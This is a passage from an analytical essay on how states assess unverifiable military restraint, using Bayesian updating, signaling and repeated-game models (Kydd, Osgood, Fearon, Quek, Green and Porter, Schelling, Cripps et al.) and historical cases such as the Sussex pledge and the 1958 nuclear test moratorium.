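Now suppose that the observer detects only half of all lapses, and knows this. A sincere state will show a lapse in 5% of months and an opportunist in 20%. The observer again sees one lapse in eight months. The likelihood ratio is now

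(0.05 × 0.95⁷) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8⁷) ≈ 0.83

and belief in the adversary's sincerity falls from 30% to about 26%. The visible record is exactly the same as before, but it now counts slightly against the promise.

A visible lapse is as damaging as before, because an opportunist is still four times as likely to show one. But a month without a visible lapse is now much weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by only about 1.19 instead of 1.5, because some of those months hide lapses. An opportunist's seven apparently clean months would contain between one and two hidden lapses on average. It now takes slightly more than eight apparently clean months to outweigh one visible lapse, and the observer has seen seven.

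| Visible lapses in eight months | Belief if the observer sees every lapse | Belief if it sees half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 63% |
| One | 65% | 26% |
| Two | 23% | 7% |

An observer that misjudges what share of lapses it detects can reach a badly wrong estimate. If it sees half of all lapses but thinks it sees them all, it will arrive at a probability of 65% when the evidence supports 26%. Washington faced a similar problem with the *Hesperian*, which Germany suggested had struck a mine. An official who accepted every such explanation would have counted too many months as free of lapses.

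The example also assumes that both types hide their lapses equally well, but an opportunist has more reason to lapse when nobody is watching. If it conceals three quarters of its lapses and a sincere state conceals none, both types show a lapse in 10% of months, and the observer can learn nothing by counting them. A sincere state therefore has a reason to make its conduct easy to see, even if it will not admit inspectors.

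### An opportunist that waits

The more closely an opportunist imitates a sincere state, the less an observer can learn from its conduct. The opportunist in these examples lapses in 40% of months. If it lapsed in only 20%, and the observer saw every lapse, one lapse in eight months would raise the observer's belief that the state is sincere only from 30% to 33%.

In the limiting case, an insincere state imitates a sincere one perfectly until breaking the promise benefits it, perhaps because it has a new weapon or a third country has lost interest. Until then it has the same lapse rate, for the same reasons, and may even punish the same officers. Both kinds of state are equally likely to behave this way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer that starts out 30% confident that the state is sincere will still be 30% confident after eight months or eighty.

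Most observers will be unsure whether an opportunist could be that patient. Suppose that half of all opportunists would imitate a sincere state perfectly and the other half would lapse in 40% of months. One lapse in eight months would then raise belief that the state is sincere from 30% to about 41%, compared with 65% in the original example. Because half the opportunists behave exactly as a sincere state would, a sincere state is at most twice as likely as an opportunist to produce any given record. Belief therefore cannot rise above about 46%, however long the good behavior lasts.

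An observer in this position needs another kind of evidence. It can find out when breaking the promise would become worthwhile and see whether the restraint lasts past that date. It can study the other government's politics and war plans, as Gerard did in Berlin. Or it can look for what game theorists call costly signals, which are acts that an opportunist would be unwilling to copy even for a larger gain later.

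### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes restate his model and test it in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

Two states meet twice. Each time, both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own type but not the other's. The types, which Yoder and Haynes call benign and hostile, correspond roughly to the sincere state and the opportunist. Both lose equally if they cooperate and the other side exploits them. They differ in what they want most:

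| Outcome for the state | Sincere | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The second meeting has these payoffs. In the first, every payoff is multiplied by *α*, which measures the stakes of the opening gesture relative to what comes later. Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to the other being sincere.

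A gesture separates the types if sincere states make it and opportunists don't. An opportunist that cooperates in the first meeting instead of defecting gives up *α*, whichever type it is facing. In return, it has a probability *t* of having fooled a sincere state, which it can then exploit for a gain of 2. It will therefore copy the gesture unless *α* is at least 2*t*.

A sincere state that cooperates gains *α* at once and 2 later if the other side is also sincere, and loses *α* if it is not. It will take the risk if *t*(*α* + 2) is at least (1 − *t*)*α*. Putting the two conditions together, the types separate when

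2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

for any *t* below one half. An observer that puts the chance of sincerity at 30% should therefore look for gestures with stakes between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the later meeting. If the stakes are smaller, an opportunist will cooperate in order to set up a better opportunity. If they are larger, even a sincere state will be too afraid of exploitation to cooperate. Within the range, cooperation is proof of sincerity, and a single kept promise does what no number of cheap clean months could do.

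Some such range exists however low the trust, because only the opportunist gives up a chance to exploit someone. Kydd offers this as an answer to offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must prepare for the worst. Rosato defends a pessimism similar to theirs in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that one great power's search for security always risks threatening another, and that this danger almost invariably makes them compete.

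But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. At 10% trust, the gesture must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 of the later stakes. At 1%, it must be worth between 0.0200 and 0.0204. No government can measure the value of sparing a class of ships that precisely, and the adversary would have to measure it the same way. Kydd's result is mathematically correct, but it is less reassuring for deeply distrustful states than it seems.

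Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game they paired players at random, gave each a type, and told both the chance that the other was sincere, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

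Cooperation was better evidence of sincerity when players had more to lose by cooperating, as the model predicts. Sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much as the second. If about half the players were sincere, as the design implies, those shares correspond to likelihood ratios of at most 1.5 in the first case and about 5 or 6 in the second, which is strong evidence but far from proof.

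Pairs of sincere players did best when the first round had intermediate stakes, which also fits the model. But at best they cooperated in the second round only just over 40% of the time. Even when each player had a two-thirds chance of facing a sincere partner, the rate peaked at 54%, while the model predicts 100%. Kydd had argued that sincere states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at the start. In the laboratory, when players began with a one-third chance of facing a sincere partner, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at most of the intermediate stakes.

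Some of the players who held back from cooperating were too suspicious. Among sincere players who would have done better to cooperate, those who defected later guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated. The players were students with a dollar at stake, and Yoder and Haynes allow that experienced policymakers deciding on war might follow the model more closely. Still, the experiment removed most of what makes real signals hard to read, since the players knew the payoffs, saw every move and never defected by accident.

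### Osgood's small steps

Long before Kydd, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way for enemies to build trust without a treaty. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state would announce a small concession, invite the other to respond in kind, and carry out the concession on schedule whether or not the other agreed to. The adversary had to be able to verify each step for itself, and no step could weaken the state's ability to retaliate against an attack. If the adversary responded, the next steps would be larger.

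If a state announces each step and its deadline, the adversary knows which acts to count and is less likely to mistake a shortage or a coincidence for a concession. The submarine pledges partly lacked this advantage.

Whether small steps add up to strong evidence depends on what an opportunist would do. Suppose that a sincere state would always take a small step and an opportunist would take it 80% of the time. Each step is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, but ten in a row have a ratio of about 9.3 and would raise an observer's belief that the state is sincere from 30% to 80%. This calculation assumes that an opportunist decides independently at each step. An opportunist that has decided to wait for a larger gain will take all ten, since it gives up little each time. If every opportunist does this, ten steps are no more informative than one.

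Osgood's rule that no step may endanger the state makes this problem worse, because a step that is safe for a sincere state will often require little sacrifice from an opportunist too. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that to show it wants only security, a state usually has to do something that leaves it more exposed to an aggressor. He thinks this remains a problem even where defense is easier than attack, although other scholars had suggested that a state could then make concessions and remain safe. When defense has the advantage, he argues, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them reveals little, and a state must make very large concessions to show that its motives are benign. In his view, a state can reveal its motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

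Montgomery illustrates the argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies. Gorbachev is also Kydd's main case, which he presents as successful reassurance.

Kydd's and Montgomery's positions are closer than they look. Kydd's model includes both of the dangers that concern Montgomery, since a gesture can carry too little risk to convince the other side or too much for a state to accept. The range between these limits narrows as trust falls, and the two disagree about how often states can find a gesture within it. Osgood's plan probably works best where trust is already moderate. When trust is at 30%, a state can misjudge the stakes by a fair amount and still send a useful signal. At 10% it almost certainly can't, and a rule against taking serious risks will usually limit it to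 gestures that are too safe to be convincing.

### Different kinds of cost

States can also send costly signals without exposing themselves to attack. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A leader sinks costs by spending money now that cannot be recovered, for example on mobilizing troops. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the state goes back on its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters will remember. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

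Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when they come and in whether they depend on what the state does later. Sunk costs come early regardless of later behavior, while the penalty for breaking one's word comes late and only if the state breaks it. Combining these features in every possible way gives four kinds of cost. Quek is mainly concerned with threats, and the last column below applies his scheme to promises of restraint.

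| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example for a threat | Example for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a military base in an ally's territory | Passing up a target that will not come again |
| Installment | Later | No | Running the base for years | Paying pensions to the workers of a closed weapons plant |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of it by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which lower the cost of fighting | Leaving a deposit that a third party returns if the promise holds |
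| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Threatening publicly | Promising publicly |

Real acts often combine several of these. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation reduced what the United States would lose in a war without making victory more likely, and so made the threat of war easier to believe. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement.

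Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read about a country X that threatens war unless country Z leaves a disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost X bore and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
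|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

High sunk costs, high reducible costs and tightly tied hands made the threat significantly more credible than a costless one. High installment costs made it more credible than low ones did, but the difference from a costless threat could be due to chance. Low costs helped only when X could recover them. With the other three kinds, a low-cost threat was slightly less credible than a costless one, though this difference could also be due to chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, since the sender could have sent a bigger one and chose not to.

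If that carries over to promises, it is bad news for governments that hope a little restraint will earn them some credit. But the wording of the threats probably influenced the answers, because the costless threats were the same in substance in all four versions, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That makes it risky to compare one kind of cost with another. The respondents were also members of the public, and they were judging threats rather than promises. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that sunk costs and tied hands also affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a state's resolve. This reduces the concern about relying on the public's judgments, but not the concern about applying results on threats to promises.

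There is good reason to think promises differ. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four kinds of cost to a state that expects artificial intelligence to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, and that wants to assure them it will not use that advantage to destroy their independence. A rival that does not believe the assurance may attack first. The paper's model has a restrained type of state, which gains nothing by exploiting the advantage, and an aggressive type, which gains a great deal.

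Sunk costs fail completely in this setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either type would lose 10 in a preventive war and that an aggressive state would gain 30 by exploiting the advantage. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 40, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 30. An aggressive state will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

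This reverses Kydd's result, in which sincere states are more willing to make the gesture. The difference comes from the size of the later prize. In Kydd's payoffs, an opportunist gains 2 by exploiting a sincere state in the second meeting. If that gain rises above 5 and nothing else changes, then at 30% trust the opportunist will copy every gesture a sincere state would dare to make, and the range in which the types separate disappears. At lower levels of trust, a smaller increase is enough. The reversal is not general, since Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains possible while power is shifting. But it suggests that restraint is least informative when the state expects to be much stronger soon.

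Tied hands can still work in Patell and Guest's model, though in a different way. If breaking the promise carries a penalty larger than 30, the aggressive state will keep it too. The rival never learns which type it is dealing with, but it no longer needs to know, because both types make and keep the promise. However, a large enough penalty is hard to find. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the country gains by it, and foreign governments may be unable to punish a state that has become dominant. Patell and Guest do cite a survey experiment that found public opinion can make assurances credible. They also suggest a reducible cost, in which the state places valuable assets with a third party and loses them if it breaks its word. But a state strong enough to ignore its promise might also be strong enough to take the assets back.

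The state may also change type after making the promise. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a restrained government becomes aggressive before the promise is put to the test. A rival that relies on the government's good intentions should hold back only if

*p* ≤ cost of fighting now ÷ cost of being exploited later

If the rival would lose 10 by fighting now and 50 by being exploited, it should accept at most a 20% chance of such a change. Germany changed in roughly this way in August 1916, when Hindenburg and Ludendorff took over the army command less than four months after the *Sussex* pledge. A signal that reveals a government's intentions is of little use once someone else is making the decisions. A large enough penalty would still restrain the new leaders if they feared it as much as the old ones did.

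### Restraint that costs nothing

A state may keep its promise because it has no choice, such as when it has run out of the weapon or the weapon does not work. In setting out the pessimists' case, Yoder and Haynes note that hostile states will probably cooperate too when exploitation is difficult, so their cooperation is not credible. If neither type of state could have broken the promise in a given month, both were certain to keep it, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the observer should leave that month out.

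Leaving such months out can change the conclusion. In the first example, the observer sees every lapse and counts one in eight months. If it then learns that the adversary had no ammunition for five of the clean months, only one lapse and two clean months remain, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 × 1.5², or about 0.56. The observer's belief that the adversary is sincere then falls from 30% to 19%, instead of rising to 65%.

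The quiet Atlantic summer of 1916 was only partly like this, because Scheer could have sent his boats out under the prize rules.

A state that knows its weapon is useless can also try to present its restraint as a concession. If the observer thinks the weapon works, eight months without a lapse will raise its belief from 30% to 92%, when it should not have changed at all. To avoid this, an observer should first identify the months in which the adversary had the weapon, a worthwhile target and a reasonable chance of success, and then count lapses. Intelligence on stocks and readiness may be more useful for this than a longer list of incidents.

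An observer should judge a state's restraint by how much an opportunist in its position would have given up. A sincere state may give up very little by keeping its promise, because it had no wish to attack, but its restraint can still be convincing if an opportunist would have given up a great deal. An observer who asks only whether the state has suffered for its promise may therefore dismiss good evidence. The observer may also mistake hardship caused by a shortage for evidence that the state chose restraint.

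A shortage that the state did choose is evidence that it intends to keep its promise. An opportunist that stopped building a weapon, or destroyed its stock, would have less to use when it broke the promise. This evidence is stronger for weapons that take longer to build.

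## Can mutual restraint survive when violations are hard to see?

An observer that has formed a belief about its adversary still has to decide how to respond to the next lapse. Retaliating against an accidental lapse may end restraint that both sides wanted, while letting a lapse pass may teach the adversary that lapses go unpunished. The better choice depends on how long the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other and how well each can see what the other does.

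Game theorists usually study this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Fearon describes as a common model of arms races since the Second World War. In each period, two states choose between restraint and attack. Suppose each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If there is only one period, each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Repetition can change this, because if one state attacks now, the other may stop holding back later.

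The discount factor *δ* determines how much the later loss matters. If *δ* is 0.9 and a period is a month, a payoff next month is worth nine tenths as much as the same payoff this month. The factor also accounts for the chance that the contest will end. A government that thinks its war has a one-in-six chance of ending each month has a *δ* of at most about 0.83.

Both states in this model would cheat if it benefited them, so any restraint between them depends on the consequences of being caught.

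### A state behind a faulty alarm

Suppose one state can cheat in secret, and the other watches it through an alarm that is sometimes wrong. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. In each period, the alarm sounds with probability *e* if the watched state holds back, and with a higher probability *q* if it cheats. The watcher holds back until the alarm sounds, and from then on both sides attack in every period.

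Let *W* be the value of continued restraint to the watched state, over and above a future of mutual attack. Restraint pays 2 more than mutual attack in the current period, and it survives into the next with probability 1 − *e*. So

W = 2 + δ(1 − e)W, which gives W = 2 ÷ [1 − δ(1 − e)]

Cheating for one period pays 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, but it raises the chance of losing *W* by *q* − *e*. The watched state will therefore hold back if

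δ(q − e)W ≥ 2

and substituting for *W* turns this into

δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + q − 2e)

With a perfect alarm, a discount factor (*δ*) of 0.5 is enough to sustain restraint. If the alarm sounds falsely in 10% of periods and detects half of all cheating, the threshold rises to about 0.77. With the same rate of false alarms, the threshold is about 0.91 if the alarm detects 30% of cheating and 1 if it detects 20%. At a threshold of 1, restraint is impossible for any state that discounts the future at all, even though the alarm is still twice as likely to sound when the state cheats. The government with a *δ* of 0.83 would hold back at a 50% detection rate but cheat at 30%.

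False alarms count twice in the formula because they narrow the difference between the outcomes for an honest state and a cheat, and shorten the period of restraint that a cheat puts at risk. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 5% therefore helps as much as catching an extra 10% of cheating.

Restraint can survive a poor alarm if a breakdown would be bad enough. If the payoff from mutual attack were −3 instead of 1, any state with a *δ* of at least 0.83 could maintain restraint even with the alarm that detects only 20% of cheating.

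Even when restraint is possible, this arrangement is wasteful. An alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate ends an honest state's restraint after ten periods on average. At a *δ* of 0.95, false alarms reduce the value of restraint, *W*, from 40 to about 13.8, a loss of about two thirds.

### Punishing an accident

The watcher can suspend restraint for a time instead of ending it for good. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe such a scheme for a cartel of firms that have promised to limit their output. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, and the price falls both when a member overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing what they would without a cartel, then return to the limits.

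The watcher could likewise answer each alarm with *N* periods of attack before returning to restraint. Cheating then doesn't pay if

(q − 2e)(δ − δᴺ⁺¹) ≥ 1 − δ

With a 10% chance of a false alarm, half of all cheating caught and a *δ* of 0.95, punitive attacks must last at least four periods to deter cheating. With four periods, restraint is worth about 29.6 to the watched state, more than twice its value when the first alarm ends restraint permanently. But the chance of catching cheating (*q*) must still be more than twice the chance of a false alarm (*e*), so a milder punishment can't sustain restraint if the alarm is too unreliable.

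In Green and Porter's model, no firm cheats, and every firm knows that prices fall only because demand is weak. They still punish one another when prices fall, because if they ignored low prices, firms could overproduce without risk and would no longer have a reason to keep to their limits on output.

A government following this scheme would have to attack an enemy that it believed to be innocent. A cabinet would be unlikely to agree to that, and two governments that could talk would both gain by skipping the punishment once. But if each expected the other to skip it, the deterrent would disappear. This part of the theory seems the hardest to carry over from cartels to wars.

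The model is more useful for interpreting intermittent compliance. Green and Porter show that price wars can be a regular part of a working cartel, though economists had often read them as the cartel collapsing and then re-forming. They think American rail freight in the 1880s was such a case, and Porter estimates that it had about one price war a year, each lasting around ten weeks. An army that holds its fire for months, attacks for two weeks and then stops again may likewise be enforcing a bargain. If so, its attacks should follow something that looked like a violation, and should end without any new concession from the other side.

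The model fits states less well than it fits railroads. Green and Porter assume a stable industry whose members all watch the same public price, and they think a scheme this complicated would normally need an explicit agreement. Enemies each rely on their own secret intelligence, so they may disagree about whether the conditions for punishment have been met. One side's measured punishment may then look to the other like an unprovoked attack.

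Green and Porter also mention that the best self-enforcing cartel gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. The same logic can favor a weaker military promise. Full restraint is impossible with the alarm that catches only 20% of cheating. But if the two states settle for partial restraint, which gives each a payoff of 2.5, and a cheat gets 3.5, restraint can hold when *δ* is at least about 0.95. The partial promise is worth less, but the temptation to break it falls by more. Some states may therefore make limited promises because fuller ones would collapse, not because they are holding something back.

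### Forgiveness and contrition

Simpler rules, such as tit-for-tat, don't need an agreement. Tit-for-tat holds back at first and then copies the other side's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized in the 1980s. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) revisits the second.

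Tit-for-tat works badly when accidents happen. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) reports that even slight noise cuts cooperation between two tit-for-tat players from 100% to 50%. After one accidental attack, the players take turns retaliating. Another accident may restore peace, but it is just as likely to leave both attacking. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time at peace, a quarter in mutual attack and half taking turns attacking.

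Generous tit-for-tat forgives some attacks at random. Grim recounts a 1992 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who found that this rule, not plain tit-for-tat, eventually prevails in a simulated population whose members make random errors. But too much generosity would invite cheating. With the payoffs used here, an attacker gains 2 from a single attack and loses 3 in the next period if the other side retaliates. A patient state will be deterred only if it expects retaliation at least two thirds of the time, so the rule can forgive at most one attack in three. At that rate, an accident will set off two further attacks on average before peace returns.

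Contrite tit-for-tat works from the other side. A state that has attacked by accident accepts one retaliation without replying, and the matter ends there.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition with a third rule, Pavlov, which switches its choice after a low payoff. They used tournaments, mathematical analysis, and simulations in which successful rules become more common. The errors they studied were mistakes in carrying out a choice, such as attacking when a player meant to hold back. Axelrod (1996), in *TourExec-Doc*, the notes to his tournament program, describes a set-up of this kind, in which all 63 rules from his second tournament play one another with an adjustable amount of noise.

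Generous tit-for-tat did very well against rules that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly, and it did not risk exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. Two Pavlov players recover from an accident after one period of mutual attack, but against an opponent that always attacks, Pavlov holds back every second period and does worse as a result.

Contrition works only if the offender knows it has offended. If one side retaliates over a false alarm, the other sees an attack it did nothing to deserve and has no reason to be contrite. Generosity works for both accidental violations and false alarms, although a generous side loses more when its adversary is an opportunist. Contrition also requires a government to be willing to admit the accident. Germany disavowed the attack on the *Arabic*, a contrite act of a sort, but suggested that the *Hesperian*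 had hit a mine. After German bombers struck London by mistake in August 1940, contrition would have required Hitler to accept the British raid on Berlin without replying.

### How large a violation to tolerate

Governments would more naturally overlook small violations and respond to large ones than forgive violations at random. This is especially true in an arms race, where the evidence is usually an estimate of how much the other side has built.

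The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke have studied how rivals limit arms without a treaty. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, they define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's policy through behavior instead of diplomatic exchanges. It counts as bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome depends on some voluntary action by both sides. They add that states rarely rely on either behavior or diplomacy alone. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares tacit bargaining with negotiation and unilateral action, and considers four complications: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation, and leaders' imperfect control over their own side.

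The following example uses the alarm model to show how imperfect intelligence affects tolerance, though the calculation is not Downs and Rocke's own. Suppose a state has promised to keep no more than 500 tanks near a border, and a violation worth making would add 100. The watcher's estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tanks. The watcher must decide how far above 500 an estimate has to be before it responds.

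| Excess that triggers a response | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the violation | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any excess | 50% | 98% | Restraint impossible |
| 25 tanks | 31% | 93% | 0.76 |
| 50 tanks | 16% | 84% | 0.66 |
| 100 tanks | 2% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 150 tanks | 0.1% | 16% | 0.87 |

A watcher that reacts to any apparent excess catches almost every violation, but it makes restraint impossible because an honest state would trigger a false alarm half the time. Tolerating an apparent excess of 100 tanks deters cheating almost as well as tolerating 50 and produces only a seventh as many false alarms. If both sides are reasonably patient, the better threshold is therefore about as large as the violation the watcher fears. Critics at home will see this as weak, since the watcher will have let estimates of 580 or 590 tanks pass.

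The threshold also has to allow for bias. If an intelligence service habitually overestimates the enemy by 50 tanks, that bias alone uses up a tolerance of 50.

Better intelligence makes the choice much easier. If the standard deviation fell to 25 tanks, a threshold of 50 would support restraint at a *δ* of only 0.52. Wittman's *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* finds that the better the verification technology is, the less often states will use it. A state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, which reduces the need for checks.

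### "No gas" and "some gas"

A threshold of 100 tanks works only if both sides know roughly where it is, and without an agreement they may not. The economist Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enemies who cannot negotiate properly need limits that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

Schelling's main example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But "no gas" avoided the questions these rules raise about how much gas, where, and in what circumstances, so each side could guess that the other would settle on it too. Schelling thinks this mattered because a failure to agree on the first attempt might have ruined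 the chance of any limit.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed gas, and all the European participants had signed it. In a later passage, reprinted as *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling says the treaty alone does not explain why they held back. It gave them a rule they could keep if they chose, but only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce it.

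A plain line also lets the other side see where a concession stops. If a negotiator who has demanded 60% retreats to 50%, he can hold there, but if he goes to 49%, his opponent will expect him to keep conceding. Schelling sees the same logic in the Korean War, where the combatants distinguished atomic weapons from all others. A limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to establish. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but not troops. Sending some troops would have left no obvious place to stop.

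Besides shaping shared expectations, simple rules make violations easier to detect. Under "no gas", a single gassed soldier is evidence of a violation. Under "gas only against soldiers", gas in a town might come from a forbidden attack or from a change in the wind. Suppose, for illustration, that the first rule catches 90% of violations with a 1% false alarm rate, while the second catches 30% with a 10% false alarm rate. The weight each side must give to future payoffs for restraint to last (the discount factor) then rises from 0.53 under the first rule to 0.91 under the second. The older ban on gas in projectiles had another weakness because it left Germany free to use canisters.

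Some blurred limits have nevertheless held for a time. The naval treaties between the world wars limited tonnage, which is purely a matter of degree, but diplomats negotiated the figures and wrote them down. Schelling's claim is about limits that enemies reach tacitly or through haphazard negotiation, so these treaties don't contradict it.

The *Sussex* pledge is a harder case. It was in writing, but its exceptions and the excuse of mistaken identity made violations hard to establish. Restraint still held for most ships. The most likely reason is that, as in the alarm model, the prospect of a sufficiently bad breakdown made up for poor monitoring. Bethmann expected a breakdown to bring the United States into the war. The pledge failed once Germany's leaders believed they could win before American troops made a difference, and clearer terms would probably not have stopped them.

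Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing cities, but the limit was also unclear in this case because military targets often lay in or near towns. The restraint lasted until bombs fell in the wrong place, which is closer to what Schelling would have predicted.

These cases suggest that a clear line helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient, though there are few of them. Schelling thought his analysis showed where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement but gave little indication of how likely one was.

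His argument favors some forms of partial compliance over others. If an air force bombs the ports but spares the capital, its enemy can see that limit and copy it. An army that cuts its shelling from ten times a week to once sets no such limit, because nothing marks once a week, rather than twice, as the place to stop. Even if both sacrifice the same amount, the air force's restraint is more likely to last.

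### How reputations fade

If restraint survives for years, the watcher may come to believe that the other side would keep its promise even when it would gain by breaking it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an opportunist can't keep such a reputation forever under imperfect monitoring.

In their basic model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and see the public record. The long-lived player is either a commitment type, which always behaves in the same way, or a normal type, which does whatever pays best over time. The opponents start with some belief *p*₀ that they are facing the commitment type, and revise it after each period. The theorem has three conditions:

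- Every signal can occur whatever the player does, so no single event proves anything.
- The signals are informative enough that an opponent with a long record could tell the player's possible actions apart.
- Opponents have a single best response to the committed behavior, and a normal player facing that response would do better in the short run by behaving differently.

If these conditions hold and the player is in fact normal, in every equilibrium the belief that it is the commitment type falls to zero with probability 1.

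A violation does less damage to a strong reputation than to a weak one. Under the lapse rates in the earlier Bayesian example, one lapse cuts an observer's trust from 30% to about 10%, but only from 99% to 96%. A trusted opportunist can therefore commit one small violation, and then another, and lose little trust each time. Together, however, the violations change the frequency of the signals, and opponents eventually notice. If the opportunist never exploited its reputation, there would be no change to notice, but opponents would also have no reason to change their beliefs after a bad signal. Without that risk, the opportunist would have no reason to comply.

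Perfect monitoring removes the problem if the commitment type always takes the same action. Any deviation then immediately reveals that a player is the normal type, so fear of exposure can keep that player honest indefinitely.

A rival state is a long-lived opponent rather than a series of strangers who each play once. Cripps and colleagues extend the theorem to this case under further technical conditions, including that the commitment type follows a rule that needs only a finite memory. Their *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) considers players who cannot tell what their opponents believe about them, which is the usual position of a government at war.

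The theorem applies only when the player is really an opportunist, so it does not imply that a sincere state will lose its good name. It also covers only behavior that a self-interested player would eventually want to abandon. If the threat of retaliation makes restraint worth keeping, as it can in the alarm example, a reputation for restraint need not fade. The theorem also does not establish how long a reputation takes to fade. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which Cripps and colleagues accept, shows that a sufficiently patient player can profit from a reputation for most of the time that matters to it, and a war may well end before the reputation fades.

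Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps creating new uncertainty about the player's type. Changes in a government's leadership do this, as when Germany's army command changed in August 1916.

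## What happened when governments stopped testing or making weapons without inspection?

Governments have several times promised to stop testing or making a weapon but did not let anyone check that they had. Four of these promises provide a rough test of the models. Two concerned nuclear explosions and missile launches, which instruments can often detect from thousands of miles away. The other two concerned warheads in storage and germs in laboratories, which outsiders could learn very little about.

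### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, found it peculiar that the Soviet Union made this promise "in bold headlines" but added in small type that it might resume testing if the Americans went ahead. A country between test series gives up little by stopping, so an opportunistic government might well have made the same announcement. The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn.

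In August Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for a year from the start of negotiations in Geneva on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Time magazine reported that the Americans had stopped "primarily on good faith", which the administration had said a year earlier it would never do, and that many officials were uneasy.

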